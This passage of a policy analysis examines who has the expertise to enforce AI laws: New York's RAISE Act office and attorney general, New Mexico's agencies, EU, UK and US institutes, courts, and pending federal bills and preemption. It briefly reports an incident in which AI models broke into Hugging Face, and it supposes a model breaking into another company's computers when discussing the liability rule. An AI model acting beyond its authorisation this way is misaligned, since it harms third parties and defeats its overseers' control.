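The fees probably matter more than these fines. S8828 makes large developers cover all the direct and indirect costs of administering the act, in "pro rata shares". It does not specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue. If the office cost $6 million a year and eight companies registered, equal shares would be $750,000 each. The Department of Financial Services already charges banks and insurers for their own supervision. Because the payment is compulsory, a developer can't stop paying when it dislikes what the office does.

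DIGIT has limited powers over the models themselves. It can receive reports, write rules and pass what it learns to other agencies. S8828 does not expressly let it test a model, inspect a data center or read the redacted parts of a company's safety framework. Unless it adopts rules that require more, its staff will mostly read what companies choose to write.

#### The attorney general's unit

New York Attorney General Letitia James can go further, because state attorneys general can issue civil investigative demands, subpoena documents and compel testimony before they file a lawsuit, as the law firm Benesch points out. On 17 November, James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, propose policy and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in her office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general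 creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

The ASSET unit will also help enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, on chatbot features for children, and on intimate images, so it covers more of the legal questions in the table than DIGIT's work on the RAISE Act does. Its leader, Cristy Phillips, was a special counsel in the Economic Justice Division of James's office. EconoTimes reports that the unit is hiring, and whether it can handle the evidence depends on people it has yet to recruit.

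James's office has also publicized a portal for whistleblowers who know of dangerous or possibly illegal AI development, Spangler reports. The portal partly makes up for the missing whistleblower section in S8828 by giving employees someone to tell, but it can't give them new legal protection.

#### The testing center

A third body may supply some of the technical skill. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University, will bring together more than 80 researchers from across the state, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). Its interim directors are the computer scientists Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia. It will use the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million public-private project. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that the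 researchers will examine, among other things, whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. The center will also train AI safety experts, according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026).

The governor's announcement lists the researchers' fields as AI safety, security and computer science. It omits biology and chemistry, although New York's definition of catastrophic risk begins with weapons. The center should recruit experts in these fields from the state's many medical schools.

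The center will also need access to models. It can buy access to public ones like any customer, but S8828 gives it no right to test a model before release. A developer can choose to give the center early access without first publishing a transparency report, because a model made available to outsiders mainly for evaluation has not been "deployed" under the act.

### What New Mexico's agencies said they needed

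New Mexico's Department of Justice would have written and enforced the rules for HB 60, but it never told legislators how many people or which skills this would take. In *Agency Bill Analysis*, written for the department, Mendez (2025) expected work on rules, administration and enforcement and noted that the bill provided no money for it. The act would not have taken effect until July 2026, so the department planned to work out the cost later and include it in its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year. According to an analysis for the New Mexico Legislature, that request could have included more full-time staff. Hilla's fiscal report put the cost from fiscal year 2027 on at "indeterminate but substantial". The New Mexico Office of Broadband Access and Expansion called the bill an "unfunded mandate".

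The courts estimated they would need $400,000 for staff under the original bill, according to Hilla. The New Mexico Department of Information Technology had no position with the duties HB 60 would create and thought it might need to add one. The committee's substitute then made state agencies expressly subject to the act, which would have raised their costs. Hilla also warned that schools and local governments might lack the expertise to assess their own systems. HB 60 would therefore have required new skills from many of the bodies it regulated as well as from the regulator.

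New staff would not have solved every problem. The state's Higher Education Department pointed out that investigators might never discover how a "black-box" system reached a discriminatory result. Residents might not even know they had something to complain about.

The 2026 bills came with no better estimates. The New Mexico Economic Development Department observed that HB 28 included no money for enforcement staff in the Department of Justice's Civil Division. New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 28* would also have let consumers sue, but only for a declaration or an injunction, plus attorney fees. It does not mention the cost of an expert witness, and without damages a consumer would have little money to pay one. The New Mexico Department of Information Technology left its cost tables for HB 141 blank, although someone would have had to decide whether a hidden mark was "extraordinarily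 difficult to remove".

In Texas, a fiscal note for the Texas Legislature on an AI bill lists the posts and their yearly cost:

| Posts | Work | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 systems analysts | Technical expertise on AI | $344,544 |
| 2 programmers | Testing and evaluating systems | $344,544 |
| 1 compliance analyst | AI policy, risk and privacy | $114,099 |
| 1 program manager | Coordination | $113,278 |
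| 1 contract specialist | Procurement and contracts | $85,869 |
| 1 technical writer | Annual report and procedures | $70,662 |

These eight posts cost about $1.07 million a year. They were largely for running a "sandbox", in which companies try out AI systems under supervision, and not for investigating violations, so New Mexico could not have just copied the list. The department would also have found it hard to estimate the cost of enforcing rules it had not yet written. But if an agency puts off the estimate until after the vote, legislators can't know whether anyone will be able to enforce the law they are passing.

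Few states are well prepared even to manage their own use of AI. A November 2026 report by the national association of state chief information officers, cited by StateScoop, found that at least 46 states have someone in charge of AI initiatives. But 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge, and 56% had no dedicated AI budget.

### The larger public institutes

The European Union, Britain and the US federal government have bodies that specialize in advanced AI. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The UK AI Security Institute tests models and does research. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department's standards agency and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

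| Body | Staff or budget | Outside advisers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, and a separate forum for interested groups | The AI Act lets the Commission demand it |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Research partners and security agencies | By agreement with developers |
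| CAISI | $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | A consortium of more than 280 organizations in 2024, AI companies among them | By agreement with developers |

The staff numbers are not directly comparable. The European figure includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and assistants, and some of the office's work is promoting AI rather than supervising it. The British figure counts only technical staff, so the UK institute may well have more people who can test a model.

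StateScoop reports that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI. That is ten times what CAISI's predecessor received in 2024, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Of the three arrangements, the EU's best separates experts from stakeholders. Members of its scientific panel must be independent of AI developers, and the panel can formally alert the AI Office to a model it thinks poses a serious risk. Companies, small firms, civil-society groups and academics have seats in a separate advisory forum, where they can argue their case.

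Britain took a looser but useful approach by giving the task force that became its institute an advisory board. In 2023 the board included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and a doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Such a board can notice when a question lies outside the staff's knowledge, though it can't do the testing for them.

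### How courts obtain expertise

An American judge doesn't need to understand machine learning before a case starts, because the parties are supposed to supply that knowledge. Each side hires its own expert witnesses, and the judge decides whether their methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear their testimony.

Oversight through lawsuits works best when both sides can afford good experts. Mark Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation, lost partly because he did not challenge the company's expert.

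#### Inspecting the training data

Experts also need access to the material they are asked to examine. In lawsuits over training data, developers have resisted handing over copies, and the parties have agreed on supervised inspection instead. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors agreed that the authors' representatives could examine training data in a secure room, on a computer without an internet connection. The representatives could not bring in phones or other recording devices.

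Such arrangements protect the data but leave the inspectors dependent on the company's equipment. The New York Times and other publishers searched OpenAI's data on virtual machines that the company provided. In November 2024 they told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI engineers had erased the search results on one machine. OpenAI denied deleting any evidence and blamed a settings change that the publishers had requested.

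The cost alone would keep most authors from trying this. At an assumed rate of $500 an hour, 150 hours of expert work costs $75,000, which is what the *Bartz* settlement paid for 25 books. Authors can share the cost in a class action, but the differences in what models memorize make one harder to bring. Protective orders often limit sensitive material to outside lawyers and experts, so the novelist may not be able to see the evidence before deciding whether to settle.

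#### Neutral help

Judges can appoint their own expert, whom the parties usually pay. They rarely do so, partly because a jury may just accept what that expert says. When Oracle sued Google over the code in Android phones, Judge Alsup appointed an economist to estimate damages independently. A court could also appoint a machine-learning researcher to run one agreed extraction test, which would avoid a dispute like the one over the 85–90% figure.

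A special master manages part of a case for the judge. Judge Alsup appointed a lawyer as special master to supervise the exchange of evidence in *Waymo v. Uber*, a trade-secret case about self-driving cars in which Waymo accused a former engineer of downloading 14,000 confidential files. In a case about stolen model weights, each company would likewise want to search the other's computers without revealing its own secrets. A special master can control who sees the evidence, but may still need an engineer to explain it.

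### Why the right people are hard to get

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. The Texas fiscal note allows about $172,000 a year for each senior AI analyst, which is generous for a state government, but AI companies have advertised research posts at more than $300,000, not counting shares. Governments can offer interesting work and a public purpose, which have helped the British institute recruit well. But a state office that needs only two or three specialists will struggle if one of them leaves.

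Some experts are easier for a state to afford because it doesn't need to outbid AI companies for them. It may therefore hire a copyright lawyer or a public-health microbiologist long before it finds someone who can test a frontier model.

#### Dependence on the companies

Governments that lack technical staff tend to turn to the companies they oversee. In November 2025 the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah announced an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners. According to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*, it was formed partly because Congress had not provided basic protections. The companies know things that no attorney general's office could find out alone. But they have an interest in which risks the task force addresses, and a person falsely accused by a chatbot has no comparable way to influence that choice.

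Access by agreement creates a similar problem. An institute that publishes a harsh report may worry that the developer will give it less time with the next model. The institutes in Britain and the United States have published critical findings anyway, but outsiders can't tell whether they softened or left out others.

Hiring from the industry is less troubling if officials choose carefully. Gilman's former employer sells security and compliance products and is not one of the large developers he will oversee. A former OpenAI safety researcher would know more about frontier models, but might still own shares in the company. The state could require such a person to sell the shares or stay out of decisions about OpenAI.

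#### Secrecy

The people best able to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons, and some biological ones, may not be free to discuss those answers. A tester who has never seen a classified design can't tell whether a model has described it correctly. Anthropic has therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, to test its models.

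A federal security clearance can take months and is generally open only to US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers in American universities. State officials also need a federal agency to sponsor them. DIGIT may therefore receive a developer's summary of a nuclear risk assessment and have no one who can check it.

#### People with no seat

Small rights holders are easy to overlook. Large publishers can sue, sell licenses and lobby, whereas an illustrator with a few hundred pictures online may never learn that a developer used them. People who appear in training data but wrote none of it are also easy to overlook.

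Hilla's report lists analyses from 11 public bodies, including the courts, the police and Sandia, but none from tenants, job applicants or borrowers, whom HB 60 was supposed to protect. This is normal for a fiscal report, which is meant to estimate public costs. But most of the concerns it records come from agencies that would have had to comply.

New York lets anyone report a suspected critical safety incident to DIGIT. Under the New York State Senate text, the office "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review those from the public. Some discretion is sensible because the office will probably receive many complaints about wrong or rude chatbot answers. But an outsider may be the first to notice an injury, and a developer has reasons to be slow to blame its own model. DIGIT could adopt a rule that it will check every public report at least briefly.

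### Sharing reports and specialists

States that can't each hire a full team could share what they learn. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan worries that some of the most serious risks may arise inside companies, from models that the public never sees. Unlike most states, New York will receive summaries of developers' assessments of those risks.

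S8828 already lets DIGIT send incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to other governmental entities at its discretion, taking into account how severe the incident was and whether the danger continues. DIGIT may also consider the risk to trade secrets and cybersecurity, and it must consider sending the reports to New York's attorney general.

The main legal difficulty is that a report shared with another state may become public there. S8828 exempts shared reports from New York's freedom-of-information law, but it can't exempt them from the receiving state's law. New Mexico's public-records act, for instance, expressly protects trade secrets but does not mention other "proprietary information", as Mendez pointed out in the analysis of HB 60. A description of a security weakness might not qualify as a trade secret. DIGIT could let officials in other states read a report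 on the shared platform without downloading it, though a court might still treat it as a public record of the receiving state.

Each additional reader of an incident report makes a leak more likely. A short report will not help an office that has no one to interpret it, so New York should share its own assessment along with the report. Several states could also jointly employ a specialist to advise them all, which would cost each state much less than hiring its own.

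Governments can also share skills by using outside auditors, since one audit could inform several governments. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a system for independent safety audits of AI models, StateScoop reports. But audit firms have to recruit from the same small group of people as regulators do. New York's plan to train AI safety experts at its new center would enlarge that group, though probably not until after the RAISE Act's first few years.

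None of this gives a small rights holder the means to take part. California's Public Utilities Commission has a program that could be adapted to help. The program makes utilities pay the reasonable costs, including expert fees, of customer groups that contribute substantially to the commission's decisions. New York already charges large AI developers for their own supervision, and the legislature could add a small amount to that charge to pay for an illustrators' association to hire an engineer when officials write rules on training data.

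## Whether one AI law or one regulator can cover these questions

Hiring specialists doesn't settle which rules they should apply. A legislature could put all these questions into one AI law under one regulator, or leave each to the field it came from. Wang and colleagues generally prefer the second course. Their argument has four steps:

1. The questions that general-purpose AI raises fall under separate bodies of law.
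2. Each body of law has its own doctrines, experts and tolerance for risk, so a rule that works in one may fail or do harm in another.
3. A single AI framework would lose these differences and overlook the people best placed to advise on them.
4. Lawmakers should therefore generally regulate the uses of AI and their consequences, whatever the technology.

Wang and colleagues also give an argument for the last step that doesn't depend on the other three. People use the same model to assess loans, which may lead to discrimination, to write children's stories, which may contain unsuitable material, and to fix computer code, which may end up with security flaws. A rule for the model itself can't deal with any of these risks in detail. It has to rely on technical properties such as size or computing power, which makes it "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

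Technical rules are also easy to get around. European law on genetically modified crops targeted those made with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues write that the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. Distilling a large AI model into one just under New York's computing threshold would be a similar workaround.

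### Objections to each step

The theft of model weights is a problem for the first step. Wang and colleagues mention it in their introduction but not among the legal fields they discuss, and it has no settled field of its own. Trade-secret, computer-crime and export law each cover some cases, and lawyers still disagree about whether distillation is theft.

Wang and colleagues could reply that a patchwork is still law and that courts often extend old rules to new facts. This is a good answer on how to punish someone who steals a model, but a weaker one on how to prevent the theft. Trade-secret law largely leaves owners to decide how much to spend on security, which makes sense when the owner bears the loss, as a soft-drink company does if someone steals its recipe. If a stolen model helps someone attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear much of the loss. A duty to protect model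 weights on their behalf probably has to come from a new rule that applies to the companies that hold the weights.

The questions have more in common than the second step implies. One web crawl can put a novel, a home address and a paper on viruses into the same model, and the same few companies hold the records. Separate authorities may each request those records, or issue conflicting orders. In May 2025 a judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted. The order preserved possible evidence of copying but reduced those users' privacy.

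But authorities can use the same facts while applying different standards. In the United States, one agency regulates cars' crash safety and another regulates their exhaust emissions. Similarly, a privacy regulator and a copyright court could use the same crawl records to answer different questions. They would still need someone to coordinate their demands, which Wang and colleagues do not discuss.

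One objection to the third step is that a single office can hire several kinds of specialist and pass on what falls outside its competence. New York's S8828 lets the state's new AI office pass on safety reports. The New York State Senate text also makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a developer that satisfies the office can still face a copyright suit.

This arrangement works partly because S8828 is narrow. The office deals with catastrophic risk and has no authority over copyright or defamation. If the legislature added those subjects, the office's head would have to prioritize among them, and illustrators' copyright complaints would probably have to wait after a serious cyberattack.

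The third step is still a better argument against a single set of rules than against a single regulator. The Federal Trade Commission enforces rules on subjects as different as credit reports and funeral prices, and nobody expects it to apply the same test to both. New Mexico's HB 60 put one department in charge of enforcement, but its mistake was using one disclosure list for both kinds of AI.

As for the fourth step, a law that applies only after harm has occurred can come too late, since paying damages does little good after an epidemic. Wang and colleagues accept this, so they say "generally" and allow exceptions.

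### Three conditions for regulating the technology itself

Wang and colleagues would allow a rule aimed at the technology only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- Rules on uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical. Their example is nuclear safety, where contamination is so severe and lasting that governments control the materials and the plants in advance.
- The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. They give the example of sexual images of real people, which image generators produce cheaply and in large numbers. A law could require the generators to have filters against such images.
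- The benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. Here they cite the argument for banning facial recognition, whose supporters think that the danger to privacy and of wrongful arrest far exceeds anything the technology offers.

Help with weapons is a strong candidate for an exception, because punishing the attacker afterward isn't enough and only a few companies would have to test their models. The security of a leading model's weights seems to qualify too, for the reason given above. False accusations don't qualify, because a court can hear the case, award damages and order the developer to stop.

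The second condition is hard to apply. Wang and colleagues want the harm to be "evidence-based", but they also say that catastrophes have little or no historical record from which to calculate a probability. A legislature that insisted on such a record would never act. It could reasonably accept indirect evidence instead, such as trials of what novices can do with a model's help, or the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

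Even where a technical rule is justified, regulators need a way to apply it. Wang and colleagues criticize SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for requiring developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. They argue that such an assessment misses how people will use the model and what safeguards surround it. This is a serious problem for a general test of harm, but less so for a narrow one, such as a test of whether a model helps with weapons, which researchers can study in uplift trials.

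### Rival views on what to regulate

Supporters of rules for frontier models themselves point to what the models may be able to do. The legislative findings in S8828 express concern that advanced systems built without diligence and reasonable precaution "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". They note that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all provide consistent and sufficient information. Mandatory reports would let the state watch for dangerous capabilities as they emerge. California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI also favored transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting for developers of such models.

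This view is closer to that of Wang and colleagues than it first appears. S8828 deals almost entirely with catastrophic risk, where Wang and colleagues are most willing to make an exception. They also concede that computing thresholds are easy to verify, spare smaller developers and allow officials to act before anyone is hurt. The two views conflict over laws that use the same thresholds for ordinary harms.

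Other writers would rely mainly on existing law. Wang and colleagues cite Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels's 2024 article, "Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI". The courts have given this view some support. The Third Circuit decided the Ross case with ordinary copyright doctrine, and judges in Delaware and Minnesota are handling false accusations by chatbots under libel law. But existing law helps only people who know they have a claim, so even this approach may need new disclosure duties.

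A third group wants one national rule in place of state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said his original FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors' summary presented uniform standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations.

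The worry about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable in general but fairly weak for frontier models, because the laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar. State laws differ far more on hiring software and companion chatbots. This group also answers a different question from the others, since a national law could still regulate either models or uses.

### What the three federal bills would bring into government

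By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three main bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their common structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department sets up evaluations and the government can block dangerous models. The bills differ in who does the testing, and so in the skills officials would need.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
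|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release of a model | Government can block it | Needs approval first | Commerce Secretary can block it |
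| Skills officials would need most | Choosing and supervising private testers | The same, and judging whether a model is safe to release | Designing and running the tests |

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would require the least from the government's own experts, although officials would still have to recognize a bad test.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had called "truly independent monitors" within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. A licensing system relies more on officials' judgment than a reporting system does, because officials must approve or refuse each model, often on incomplete evidence. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's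 current approach. It could at least make public the standards that officials now apply in private.

The SAFE AI Act would bring the most expertise into government. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them, which would require biologists and security engineers as well as machine-learning researchers. The bill would also let CAISI, the federal AI standards center, require specified levels of human oversight and limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. No older field of law covers how fast a technology improves, so the first step of Wang and colleagues' argument does not fit this question either.

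#### Whether anyone can do the testing

All three bills rely on somebody knowing how to run these evaluations. In comments on an OpenAI blueprint for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods "that do not yet exist". A law could give an agency time to develop them. The SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028. Only the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once.

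The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The companies will therefore choose auditors before Congress has decided what an audit should contain.

#### What the bills would leave to other law

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the three bills address dangerous models. A novelist would still need copyright law, and someone whose voice a model had cloned would still depend mostly on state law. The bills fit Wang and colleagues' advice fairly well, because they single out the technology mainly where the possible harm is catastrophic.

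The SAFE AI Act's liability rule may reach further, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The rule would clearly cover a model that breaks into another company's computers. It might also cover a chatbot that falsely accuses a roofer of fraud, since the roofer is a third party and the developer did not intend the accusation. If Congress wants to leave defamation to the states, it should specify in the final text whether producing a statement counts as an action.

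Whether the federal bill would cover the theft of model weights is uncertain for a different reason. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises incident reporting, but whether a developer would have to report a theft that has hurt nobody depends on how the bill defines an incident. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* shows that an earlier federal draft used the states' term "critical safety incident". If Congress also copied the states' definition, the bill would have the same injury threshold as the state laws.

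### Federal override of state laws

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Congress can do this expressly, and courts also set aside state laws that conflict with federal ones. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general override of state AI laws.

Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws have tried several times to get one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, since a president can't repeal them by executive order.

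In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that these could include three state laws on frontier developers. Trahan's office answered in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would make the leading state rules national standards and send incident reports to both federal and state regulators. The draft would thus have overridden the state laws that differ least from one another.

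A Senate draft in September combined an override of state laws with stronger federal powers. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Two days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause urged the Senate to set binding standards and leave states free to go further. The coalition wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" in a letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group.

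Neither side got a vote in the House that summer. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill after the midterm elections.

By contrast, none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says that it leaves room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards. The change is clearest in Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, since the July version was meant to make standards uniform. Obernolte, who led that version, has not formally joined the new one.

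Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to start again under the new Democratic majorities. A president who opposes strict regulation could also veto a bill or demand an override in return for signing it.

States have a reasonable case for keeping their laws in the meantime, because Congress can learn from how they work. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, Ziosi (2026) expects how the state carries out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere. But a federal law that protected "stronger" state laws could cause disputes. If it required fuller incident reports than New York's law but allowed 15 days to file them instead of 72 hours, a developer could argue that the state law was not stronger overall. Congress could avoid this by letting states enforce any requirement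 that a company can meet while also obeying federal law.

New York has already planned for a federal reporting rule. S8828 allows the state's AI office to accept federal incident-reporting requirements that are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. A developer that chose this route would follow the federal rules and send New York a copy of each report at the same time. Breaking the federal rules would also violate New York law. The option covers only incident reports, so the other duties in S8828 would remain.
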